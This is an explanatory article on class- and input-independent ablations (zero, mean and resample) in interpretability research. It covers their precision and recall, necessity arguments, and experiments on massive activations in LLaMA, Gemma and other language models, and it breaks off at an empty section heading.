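# Ablation without contrast pairs or labels: what class- and input-independent interventions reveal about neural networks

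## What is an intervention that depends on neither the input nor a label?

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers to turn an input into an output. Interpretability researchers study these numbers to learn how the network produces its output. In one standard experiment, called an intervention, a researcher overwrites the value computed by one part of the network, lets the rest run as usual, and measures the change in the output. A large change suggests that the part mattered.

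The researcher must choose what to replace the old value with. The new value can come from a second input that differs from the first in only one respect, or it can be learned from labelled examples. The simplest option is to use a value that depends on neither the current input nor a label, such as zero, the part's average value, or the value the part had on some unrelated input. Such interventions are class- and input-independent, or input-independent for short. Most are ablations, which aim to remove the part's contribution. Input-independent interventions work on any task because they don't require matched inputs, and they are older than the study of network internals. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, trace them to earlier work that blanked out image pixels or words in a text to see which ones a model relied on.

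### Inside a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Given "The key", a model that has learned English should give "is" a higher probability than "are", because "key" is singular.

At each token position the model keeps a list of numbers, a vector, that researchers call the residual stream. At the start this vector encodes only which token stands there and at what position. Each layer then adds to it. First the layer's attention heads add their outputs, and then its MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) adds one more. With $\mathrm{Resid}^{(i)}$ for the vector after layer $i$, and $k$ numbering the heads in that layer, this gives

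$$\mathrm{Resid}^{(i)} = \mathrm{Resid}^{(i-1)} + \sum_k \mathrm{Attn}^{(i,k)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(i)}.$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. After "The key to the cabinets", the verb must agree with "key", three words before the end, so some head would have to carry forward the information that "key" is singular. An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The values between the two matrices are its neurons.

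A component is any part of a network that a researcher can overwrite on its own: a neuron, an attention head, an MLP block, or a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of neurons. An activation is the value that a component takes on a given input. GPT-2 small, an old 124-million-parameter model that researchers still use for experiments, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. The models that Li and Subramani (2026) examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

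Every component adds its output to the same stream, so any later component can use it, even one several layers later. Overwriting an activation can therefore change the network's output through many paths at once.

### The indirect effect

Let $z$ be a component, $z_1$ its activation on an input $x$, and $z_2$ some other value. An intervention replaces $z_1$ with $z_2$. The researcher runs the network normally up to the component, sets its activation to $z_2$, and then computes everything after it from the altered value. The network's weights don't change, so later components apply the same functions to different values.

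The usual measure of the result is the indirect effect. It comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics about causes that act through something in between, and it is the foundation on which Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, built their survey of interpretability research. In the notation of the survey's 2024 preprint the formula is

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; x; z, z_1, z_2) = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2)).$$

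Here $m$ is a metric, any single number that measures the model's behaviour. For "The key", a natural choice is $m = p(\text{is}) - p(\text{are})$, the model's preference for the correct verb. The first term is that preference in an ordinary run, where the component takes its natural activation $z_1$. The second is the preference on the same input when the researcher sets the component to $z_2$. The operator "do" indicates that the researcher set this value instead of finding an input that produces it.

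In an invented example, the intact model gives "is" a probability of 0.60 and "are" 0.10, so $m$ is 0.50. With $z_2$ in place, the probabilities become 0.45 and 0.25, and $m$ falls to 0.20. The indirect effect is 0.30, which is how much more the component's own activation supported the right verb than $z_2$ did on this input. A different $z_2$ could have given a different effect for the same component, and a negative effect would mean that the replacement improved the model's answer. Researchers usually average the effect over many inputs.

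When the metric is a loss, higher is worse, so the subtraction is reversed and the ablation gap is the increase in loss.

The phrase "without labels" describes how $z_2$ is chosen, but the metric may still need them. Computing $p(\text{is}) - p(\text{are})$, for example, requires knowing that "is" is right. Li and Janson avoid this by measuring how far the ablated model's predictions move from those of the intact model, so the whole experiment can run on unlabelled text. With this metric, no ablation can score better than the intact model, and if an ablation happens to correct one of the model's mistakes, the correction is counted as damage.

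### Three families of replacement

In an appendix, Mueller and colleagues sort interventions by what $z_2$ depends on.

They call the first family input-dependent, though "input-specific" is a clearer name for the version that matters here. To study agreement, the researcher runs the model on "The keys", stores the component's activation, and writes it into a run on "The key". This procedure is called counterfactual patching, and the two phrases are a minimal pair because they differ only in grammatical number. The new activation still reflects an article followed by the noun "key", but the noun is now plural. The researcher needs a partner for every test input that flips the correct answer and usually aligns with the original token by token.

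Class-dependent interventions need labels instead of pairs. A researcher might collect sentences marked singular or plural, train one replacement that pushes the model towards "are", and apply it to "The key", "The dog" and every other input. The survey's example is a study by Li, Davies and Nadeau (2024), who learned a mask over a language model's connections that keeps it from producing toxic text. Labels such as "toxic" are hard to assign unambiguously. The preprint defines the intervention as the same for every input, while the journal version fixes it only within a class, so toxic and non-toxic inputs could receive different treatment.

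The third family of interventions depends on neither the input nor a label. A researcher can ablate a component on "The key" without a plural partner or a collection of labelled sentences. Choosing $z_2$ requires no data for zero ablation and only a sample of inputs for the other common methods. According to the survey, these interventions have high recall because they show whether any of the information in a component is necessary, but low precision because they may also disturb information unrelated to the task.

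### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Here $z(x)$ is the activation of component $z$ on input $x$, and $D$ is a reference distribution of inputs. Three methods account for most interventions of this kind.

**Zero ablation** sets

$$z_2 = 0.$$

The researcher runs the model on "The key" as far as the component, replaces all of the component's numbers with zeros at each token position, runs the rest of the model, and reads the probabilities of "is" and "are". For a whole head or MLP block, this removes one term from the sum that makes up the residual stream. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits the method, as applied to heads, to Michel and colleagues, who tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT in 2019. Testing each head separately takes one evaluation per head. Researchers also zero many components together, as Li and Subramani do with entire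 circuits, which are small sets of components said to carry out a behaviour.

It is easy to zero the wrong values when ablating an attention head. In GPT-2, each layer concatenates its heads' outputs and multiplies the result by a matrix, the output projection, which mixes them. To silence one head, a researcher must zero its output before this multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that applied the zeros afterwards, which removed an arbitrary slice of all the heads' combined output. The mistake would not have been apparent from the faulty scores alone, but on a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, they had almost no correlation with the correct scores across the 144 heads (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

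When Li and Janson zero a component, they leave its activation unchanged at the first position. That position holds the same padding token for every input, so it carries no information about which input the model received. Attention heads may also attend to it by default when nothing else in the text gives a strong signal.

**Mean ablation** replaces the activation with its average over the reference distribution:

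$$z_2 = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[z(x')].$$

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a chosen set of inputs. This average is $z_2$, and running the model on "The key" with that value in place gives the second term of the indirect effect. Researchers usually compute a separate average for each token position; Li and Janson computed theirs from 20,000 samples. Researchers often mean-ablate everything outside a proposed circuit, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), to test whether the circuit can perform the task alone.

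Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that replacing an activation with its average over a reference set removes the information that varies across the set and preserves what is constant. Suppose the set consists of phrases made of "The" and a noun, with half of the nouns singular and half plural. A neuron that is high for singular nouns and low for plural ones then gets a value in the middle, which no longer indicates that "key" is singular. But the average still reflects the presence of a noun after an article, because every phrase has one. If all the sampled nouns were singular, the average would reflect that too, and the ablation would remove nothing relevant to the choice of verb.

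Averages by position can leak information about the input in another way. If one prompt is longer than all the rest, the average at its last position is that prompt's own activation, so the ablation changes nothing there. Li and Janson, whose prompts varied in length, solved this problem by pooling all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

**Resample ablation** takes the activation from one input drawn at random:

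$$z_2 = z(x'), \qquad x' \sim D, \quad x' \text{ independent of } x.$$

For "The key", the draw might be "Rain fell". The researcher runs the model on that phrase, stores the component's activation at each position, and writes the stored values into a run on "The key". A single draw can be unrepresentative, so it is sensible to average the metric over many draws or many inputs. Li and Janson use only the first tokens of the drawn text when it is longer than the current text, and pad it on the left when it is shorter.

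Resample ablation produces $z_2$ the way mean ablation with a sample of one would, which is how Mueller and colleagues describe it, but the two methods do not converge as the sample grows. Mean ablation averages the activations and passes that single value to the rest of the network. Resample ablation runs the rest of the network on each value separately and then averages the results. The results would agree if everything after the component were linear, but in a transformer it is not. Resampling also guarantees that the component takes a value it actually produces on some input, which averaging does not.

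The names for these interventions are less settled than the formulas. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses "patching ablation" for the minimal-pair method and also, in a footnote, for using an activation from a random unrelated input. The graphpatch library's documentation page *What is activation patching?* notes that "ablation" usually means constant values, then treats the term as interchangeable with "activation patching". To know what an experiment did, a reader therefore has to check where $z_2$ came from.

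### A test for total ablation

Li and Janson offer a criterion that does not rely on names. An ablation is total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input. In their notation, $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x, a)$ is the output of model $\mathcal{M}$ on input $x$ when component $\mathcal{A}$ has the value $a$. A total ablation computes

$$\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, A), \qquad A \perp\!\!\!\perp X,$$

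where $X$ is a random input, $A$ is the replacement, which may itself be random, and the last expression means that knowing one gives no information about the other. If $A$ may depend on $X$, the ablation is partial.

After a total ablation, a component gives the rest of the network no information about the current input. Zero and mean ablation meet this condition because they replace the activation with a constant. Resampling also meets it because the replacement is drawn without regard to the current input. So does optimal ablation, Li and Janson's method, which searches for the constant that does the least harm. Counterfactual patching does not, because the activation borrowed from "The keys" might reveal that the current input concerns a key, and later components might use that information.

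Li and Janson's test is based on what information still reaches the network, whereas the survey's three families are defined by what the researcher had to know to choose $z_2$. Several common methods are therefore classified differently under the two schemes. For example, a single replacement learned from labelled sentences is constant once training ends, so it passes the independence test even though it needed labels.

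| Replacement value | What the researcher must supply | Total ablation? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | Yes |
| Mean over general text | Unlabelled text | Yes |
| Activation on a random input | Unlabelled inputs | Yes |
| Mean over task prompts | Prompts from the task | Yes |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | Task prompts altered by design | Yes, unless the mean varies with the input's form |
| One value learned for a class and used on every input | Labelled examples | Yes |
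| Original activation plus noise | The activation's typical spread | No |
| Activation on the other half of a minimal pair | A partner for every input | No |

### Borderline cases

The survey counts mean ablation as input-independent whether the average comes from general text or from task-specific data, but the two averages remove different things, so a description of mean ablation is incomplete without the reference set. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) studies how language models do sums, using averages from a large set of arithmetic prompts that shares no operand pairs with the evaluation. The averages are specific to each token position, and during the ablation each position receives the average from comparable positions in other prompts. This requires no labels or pairs, but somebody had to know that the task was arithmetic and write prompts whose positions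 line up. The averages also keep whatever those prompts have in common. If a neuron's only role were to register that the text is a sum, this ablation would leave it nearly unchanged, and the experiment would count it as unnecessary. Ablating it with an average over general text would reveal its role.

Averaging over corrupted prompts relies more on the researcher's knowledge of the task. Wang and colleagues studied unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". One way to find the answer is to notice that "John" occurs twice and choose the other name. Every sentence of this kind repeats a name, so an average over the task's own prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which is part of what the model needs. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names.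 In the agreement example, a researcher might average over "The sheep" and "The deer", which keep the article and noun but don't show whether the noun is singular or plural.

Such an average contains no information about the names in the current sentence and uses no label. But it depends on a designed contrast, because the researchers decided beforehand which information the ablation should destroy and wrote prompts that lack it. Li and Janson therefore class this method, which they call counterfactual mean ablation, among those that researchers must adapt by hand to each task. Wang and colleagues took each average only over sentences with the same template, to preserve a word's grammatical role. Their replacement depends on the current sentence's template, so the ablation is partial under a strict reading of the independence test. Li and Janson's version averages across templates and passes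 the test.

Added noise raises the opposite difficulty, since it needs no knowledge of the task and yet fails the test. The replacement is

$$z_2 = z_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 3\sigma),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the component's activation over some dataset. Mueller and colleagues list it under input-dependent interventions, because $z_1$ appears in the formula, but they consider it closer in spirit to the input-independent family: it picks out components with any influence on the output, whatever the influence is about. For Li and Janson it is a partial ablation that applies to any task.

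Added noise can leave more of the original signal than one might expect. If the noise has standard deviation $3\sigma$, its variance is nine times that of the activation, so a tenth of the variance in $z_2$ still comes from the input. That is little for one neuron, but a head's output consists of many numbers. Suppose 64 of them carry the same signal and each receives independent noise. Averaging them reduces the noise's standard deviation by a factor of eight, to $0.375\sigma$, while the signal's stays at $\sigma$. A later layer that adds these numbers up can therefore recover most of the signal, so a small drop in performance after adding noise is weak evidence that the model could do without the component.

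## What do recall and precision mean for an intervention?

Recall and precision are measures from the testing of search engines and classifiers. Recall is the share of relevant items that a search finds, and precision is the share of found items that are relevant:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant items found}}{\text{all relevant items}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant items found}}{\text{all items found}}.$$

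Mueller and colleagues compare interventions by recall and precision. They rate input-independent interventions as high in recall and low in precision relative to the other families, and they give counterfactual patching the opposite rating. They consider patching precise because "The key" and "The keys" differ only in grammatical number, so only components that respond to number should show an effect. Its recall is low because a component can matter for the task and still have the same activation on both phrases. In their preprint, they don't rate class-dependent interventions, so the comparison is in practice between ablation and patching.

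Mueller and colleagues base their ratings on reasoning about how the interventions work, and they report no experiment that counts hits and misses. In the journal version, they also remark that researchers seldom measure selectivity, which is how far an explanation covers the phenomenon of interest and little else. Researchers tend to assume that a small circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour will also be selective, and Mueller and colleagues want someone to test that assumption.

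Their reasoning also switches between counting components and counting the information inside a component. When they call patching low in recall, they mean that it fails to find some components. When they call ablation low in precision, they mean that it disturbs unrelated information inside a component along with the rest. An intervention can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Counting components

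Suppose a model has 100 attention heads, and a researcher wants to find the ones that help it continue "The key" with "is". Only twelve do, and four of those carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The other eight do work that any such sentence needs, such as detecting that the noun phrase has ended and a verb should follow.

The researcher first ablates each head in turn and flags every head whose ablation lowers the model's preference for "is". This flags 30 heads, including 11 of the 12 helpers and all four number heads. The researcher then patches each head with its activation on "The keys". This flags five heads: the four number heads and one irrelevant head.

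| Heads that count as relevant | Ablation: recall | Ablation: precision | Patching: recall | Patching: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 that help predict the verb | 92% (11 of 12) | 37% (11 of 30) | 33% (4 of 12) | 80% (4 of 5) |
| The 4 that carry number | 100% (4 of 4) | 13% (4 of 30) | 100% (4 of 4) | 80% (4 of 5) |

Both rows describe the same two lists. Patching has a recall of 33% if the target is every head the task uses, and 100% if the target is only the heads that carry the contrast. Its low recall is therefore a problem for a researcher who wants the whole mechanism, but not for one who wants to know where the model stores grammatical number. The narrower target also lowers ablation's precision from 37% to 13%, because seven useful heads now count as false positives. Even 37% is about three times the precision expected from a random list, since 12% of all heads are helpers.

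*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the same limit with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses any component that detects that the sentence is about a political leader or represents that the answer should be a country, because both prompts share these properties.

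The researcher can widen the contrast, though. For the sentences about Mary and John, Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter the prompt. Swapping the two roles while keeping the names in place traces the value and position of the correct name. Replacing the repeated name with a third one traces how the model detects the repetition. They recommend changing all the names to find and confirm all relevant components. If the partner prompt is altered until it shares nothing with the original, the experiment becomes resample ablation. Patching's recall therefore depends on the partner prompts, so a paper that reports a patching result needs to include them.

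The metric also helps determine the target. Suppose that one of the eight general-purpose heads merely signals that a verb comes next, and that ablating it halves both probabilities, from 0.60 and 0.10 to 0.30 and 0.05. The difference $p(\text{is}) - p(\text{are})$ falls from 0.50 to 0.25, so the head goes on the list. The ratio of the two probabilities stays at six, so a researcher who measured that instead would have seen no effect. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, observe that the metric and the counterfactual input both help define the task. For instance, if the partner sentence swaps a name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

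Finally, a method's precision and recall depend on the threshold above which a component counts as a cause. Interventions produce effects of all sizes, and as Mueller points out, researchers often choose this threshold arbitrarily. A stricter threshold might reduce the 30 heads to 15, which would probably improve precision and lower recall.

### Counting information

The other reading applies within a single component. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". The model's activations may reflect that the text is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a fact about a location. Ablating an activation will affect the output if any of this information matters to it. With patching, the researcher can choose which information to change. An activation from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark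 but keeps the language, and one from "Il Colosseo è dentro" does the reverse.

For an intervention, recall can be read as the fraction of a component's relevant information that the intervention removes, and precision as the fraction of the removed information that is relevant. A total ablation then has high recall almost by definition, though it doesn't remove information that the reference inputs share.

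The precision of ablation depends on what information the component carries. If a neuron carried only grammatical number, zeroing it would remove only number, and ablation would be as precise as patching. Ablation therefore has low precision in general only if network components usually carry several kinds of information at once. This is more plausible for an attention head or an MLP block than for a well-chosen direction in activation space.

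Removing all the information from each component does not guarantee a complete list of the important ones, because the output may hardly change if another component supplies the same information or makes up for the loss. Mueller, the survey's lead author, wrote in 2024 that ablation-based methods probably have much lower recall than researchers expect, and that nobody knows how many components they miss. That warning is about lists of components, so it is compatible with the survey's "high recall" rating if the rating refers to information, but hard to reconcile with it if the rating means that ablation finds nearly everything that matters.

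### The problem of ground truth

The example above gave us the numbers 12 and 4, but in a real model nobody knows them, and finding them is the reason for running the experiment. *MIB* (Mueller et al.) acknowledges this: "If we knew the ground-truth circuit, we could instead compute precision and recall." Researchers therefore need a substitute for the ground-truth circuit when they evaluate a method.

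One option is to build a network whose algorithm is known. The tool Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its user knows which components implement the program. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in these networks are zero, unlike in trained ones. This matters for judging ablation because replacing an activation with zero is unusually harmless when most are already zero.

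Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to follow known circuits. They assigned each component of the known circuit to a component of the new network. During training, they swapped activations from other inputs into both networks at once and penalised the new network whenever its output differed from the original's. An earlier version of this procedure allowed the rest of the network to influence the answer. Gupta and colleagues prevented this by also swapping activations outside the circuit and penalising any resulting error. Their collection has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the circuit for the Mary-and-John task.

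These models have known circuits, but they are a lenient test of precision. Each model performs a single task, so its components carry little unrelated information that an ablation could disturb. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that the training allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant to the output. Resampling preserves this constant, but zeroing removes it and could damage the output. Zero ablation could therefore wrongly flag a component that resample ablation correctly excludes.

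Another substitute is a circuit worked out by hand in an ordinary model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) treats the search for a circuit as a classification problem in which each connection between components is either in the published circuit or outside it. It reports the true-positive rate, which is recall, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of irrelevant connections that a method wrongly includes. A method can have a low false-positive rate and still have poor precision. In the 100-head example, ablation wrongly flags 19 of 88 irrelevant heads, a rate of 22%, yet 63% of the heads it flags are irrelevant. The imbalance between irrelevant and relevant items is worse for connections. If there were ten irrelevant connections for every relevant one, a method that found all the relevant ones and wrongly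 included 10% of the rest would have a precision of only 50%.

Conmy and colleagues warn that the published circuits probably include superfluous connections and omit important ones. The version they used for the Mary-and-John task has 1,041 connections. Human analysts also found these circuits through interventions, using altered prompts they chose themselves, so a method that uses similar prompts has an advantage. When the best algorithms in *CircuitKIT* (2026) reproduced the behaviour perfectly on a patching test, they recovered only 60–67% of the 15 heads that the toolkit treats as canonical, and those heads are only part of the published circuit. The scores don't show whether the algorithms missed something or found a different circuit that works equally well.

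There may not be a single correct list. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on, and many different circuits inside it reproduced its behaviour without error. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five larger language models and found that circuits with different connections appeared to carry out the same computation. A method could therefore recover one such circuit perfectly and still score badly against another.

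Both results concern circuits that suffice to reproduce a behaviour. The set of all components that contribute in the intact model may still be unique, and it may be much larger than any of these circuits. A grader has to decide whether a method should recover a sufficient circuit or the full set, as with the 12 heads and the 4.

Many researchers avoid needing a true list by scoring faithfulness, but this is a poor proxy for recall or precision. They keep a proposed circuit, replace everything outside it, and compare the output with the full model's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the score chooses between circuits of equal size. Among circuits from four discovery methods, the one that reproduced the model's answers less well got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Geng, Zhang and colleagues measured the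 reproduction of answers under resampling, so this result is partly a disagreement between two intervention-based scores. They found stronger evidence in Gupta and colleagues' models, where some altered circuits scored better than the known circuits while reproducing substantially less of the behaviour.

None of these substitutes measures the information that an intervention removes from a component. For that, researchers use probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. They run probes for properties that the intervention should leave alone and check whether the readings change. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) defines selectivity as

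$$\mathrm{Sel} = 1 - \frac{d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p^{\text{after}}, p^{\text{before}})}{m(p^{\text{before}})},$$

where $p$ is the probe's probability distribution over the possible values of the other property, $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability), and $m$ is the largest shift possible from the starting point. Suppose a researcher removes grammatical number from an activation, and a probe's confidence that the noun is inanimate drops from 0.9 to 0.6. The distance is 0.3, the largest possible shift is 0.9, and selectivity is 0.67. The natural partner of this score is completeness, the extent to which the intervention changes the property it aims at, and *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reports a trade-off between the two for every technique it covers.

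Probes need labels, so they can detect damage only to properties that someone has labeled. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) face the same problem in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, where they evaluate methods that split activations into features. Because the true features are unknown, they build a benchmark from labels such as the two names and their order, which they accept may undervalue features that don't match human categories. A probe may also detect a property that the model never uses, in which case disturbing it does no harm. Testing the model on other tasks avoids both problems, and ablation looks imprecise by that measure. Li and Subramani found that ablating one task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks hurt other tasks about as much as ablating those tasks' own circuits.

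## What does a drop in performance show about necessity?

Researchers usually ablate a component to find out whether the network needs it. If performance doesn't drop, they can firmly conclude that the network doesn't need the component. If performance drops, they have to rule out other explanations before concluding that it does.

When a component's output is fixed to a constant, the network's output can depend on the input only through other routes. Suppose a researcher fixes the output of one attention head, and the model still prefers "is" after "The key" and "are" after "The keys". The head's output is now the same for both phrases, so the model must be getting information about whether the noun is singular or plural from somewhere else. A single constant that gives this result is enough to show that, given the rest of the network, the model did not need the head's information for this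 task.

A drop does not prove the reverse, because a different constant might have caused none. Let $L(c)$ be the model's average loss when the component holds the constant $c$, and $L_0$ the loss of the intact model. The network needs the component's information only if every constant does some harm:

$$\min_c L(c) > L_0.$$

An experiment with one constant $c$ measures $L$ at only one point. Since $L(c)$ can't be lower than the minimum, the ablation gap $L(c) - L_0$ is only an upper limit on the damage from losing information. To establish necessity, a researcher has to search for the least harmful constant, as optimal ablation does, and still find a gap.

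The same reasoning applies to resample ablation, although its replacement value is random. At least one of the values drawn must give a loss no higher than their average, so if resampling leaves the average loss at $L_0$, some constant replacement gives a loss of at most $L_0$.

All of this concerns average performance. An ablation that makes some correct answers wrong and corrects the same number of wrong ones leaves the average unchanged, even though the component influenced all of those answers.

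### The constant part and the varying part

A component's activation on input $x$ can be split in two:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation over a reference set of inputs, and $\delta(x)$ is the activation on $x$ minus that average. Only $\delta(x)$ carries information about the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$.

A hypothetical neuron has an activation of 5.2 on singular nouns and 4.8 on plural ones, so its constant part is 5 and its varying part is plus or minus 0.2. Mean ablation sets it to 5 for every noun, which erases grammatical number and changes little else. Zero ablation also erases number, but it shifts the activation by about 25 times the 0.2 that carried the information. If later components work properly only when this neuron is near 5, zeroing it will disrupt them, even if none of them uses the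 difference between 5.2 and 4.8. A network can therefore depend on only the constant part of a component's activation.

Running both ablations on the same component helps to separate the two cases.

| Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| No drop | No drop | The network needs neither part |
| Drop | No drop | The network needs a constant near $\mu$ but not the variation |
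| Drop | Drop | The network probably needs the variation, unless some other constant would do less harm |
| No drop | Drop | The network doesn't need the variation, and $\mu$ happens to be a harmful value |

Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation is useful only if the mean activation $\mu$ is well away from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) ran both ablations on the 1% of units most responsive to each grammatical phenomenon it tested. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the performance drops from the two ablations correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. This agreement is to be expected, because the average activations in these models are around 0.0001 or less, so the two ablations set the units to almost the same values. In GPT-2, whose averages are often clearly different from zero, the correlation was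 only 0.541.

The same experiment shows why a drop in performance needs a baseline. Mean ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, but mean ablation of randomly chosen units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the drop did not depend on which units the researchers picked.

### Massive activations

The clearest case of a needed constant is a few very large numbers in the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes them in LLaMA2-7B, an open model from 2023. On a short sentence, the residual stream after a middle layer holds about 40,000 numbers with a median size of 0.2. At most four of them are massive, and the largest is around 2,600. These massive values always occur in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

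These values change little from one text to another. Over 100 texts, the largest had a mean of 2,556.8, about 18 times its standard deviation of 141.0. For an activation of median size, the standard deviation was larger than the mean.

Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They computed the means from 100 texts in a general corpus. They measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) and average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and question answering.

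| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their means | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Three of the five tests offer two answers and the other two usually offer four, so guessing would score about 40%. Setting four numbers to zero left the smaller model no better than chance. But the model did as well as it did unaltered when mean ablation made those numbers the same for every text, so they don't hold information vital to everything the model does, even though the drop alone might suggest they do.

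As a control, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed an equal number of activations of about median size, and performance did not fall. This shows that not every edit to four activations breaks the model. But it is a weak control for the size of the edit, because it changed each activation by about 0.2, while zeroing the massive activations changed them by hundreds or thousands. Setting the massive activations to their means is a better test of size. It typically shifted the largest by something like 141, roughly 700 times the median activation, and did no harm.

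Such shifts have little effect on the model because normalisation rescales the residual stream to a fixed length before each attention or MLP block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that the massive activations account for most of the stream's length before rescaling and keep almost fixed proportions to one another. After rescaling, a token that has them therefore has nearly the same values whatever the text. Many attention heads attend to these tokens by default. The vector they receive from them is almost identical each time, so it acts as a bias, a constant added to a layer's output. Zeroing the massive activations removes this default.

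The argument has a small gap for LLaMA2-7B. Two of the model's four massive activations sit on the first full stop or line break, and the position of that token differs between texts. Setting the activations to their means fixes their values but not their positions, which still carry some information about the input. This objection doesn't apply to LLaMA2-13B, which has massive activations only at the first token, and the outcome there was the same.

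Some image models have extra "register" tokens that belong to no part of the image, and earlier researchers had suggested that these registers gather information about the image as a whole. Sun, Chen and colleagues also used the method to test this idea, replacing every register, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four models. The models could therefore classify images about as accurately without any information the registers may have gathered about each image.

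In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) zeroed the few weights that give rise to massive activations in the Llama 3 family. In the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, zeroing about 0.00004% of the weights reduced average accuracy from 81.3% to 38.1%. This result extends the collapse to much larger models, but without a counterpart to mean ablation, it can't show on its own whether the model lost a constant or information.

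### The re-examination across more models

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 18 models and found massive activations in 17. The table gives WikiText perplexity for eight of the models, with the usual start-of-text marker in place.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to their means |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
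| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |

Some models need their massive activations to perform well, but others don't. OPT-6.7B and GPT-2 performed about as well with these activations set to zero, so they needed neither the activations' constant value nor the variation around it. An activation's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Owen and colleagues found no feature that reliably distinguishes the models that collapse from those that don't.

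The claim that the variation is dispensable held almost everywhere. The main exceptions were Gemma 3 models run without the start-of-text marker. In Gemma-3-12B, perplexity rose from 14.35 to 15.87 when the massive activations were set to zero and to 14.91 when they were set to their means, so using means prevented only part of the increase. In this model, massive activations also occur on ordinary words, where their values may depend more on the text. Owen and colleagues used one mean for first tokens and another for all other positions, and the second may have been a poor substitute for the values in such a mixed group. The result is consistent with the variation mattering slightly, but a better-chosen constant might have done no harm.

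### Attention heads and mathematics

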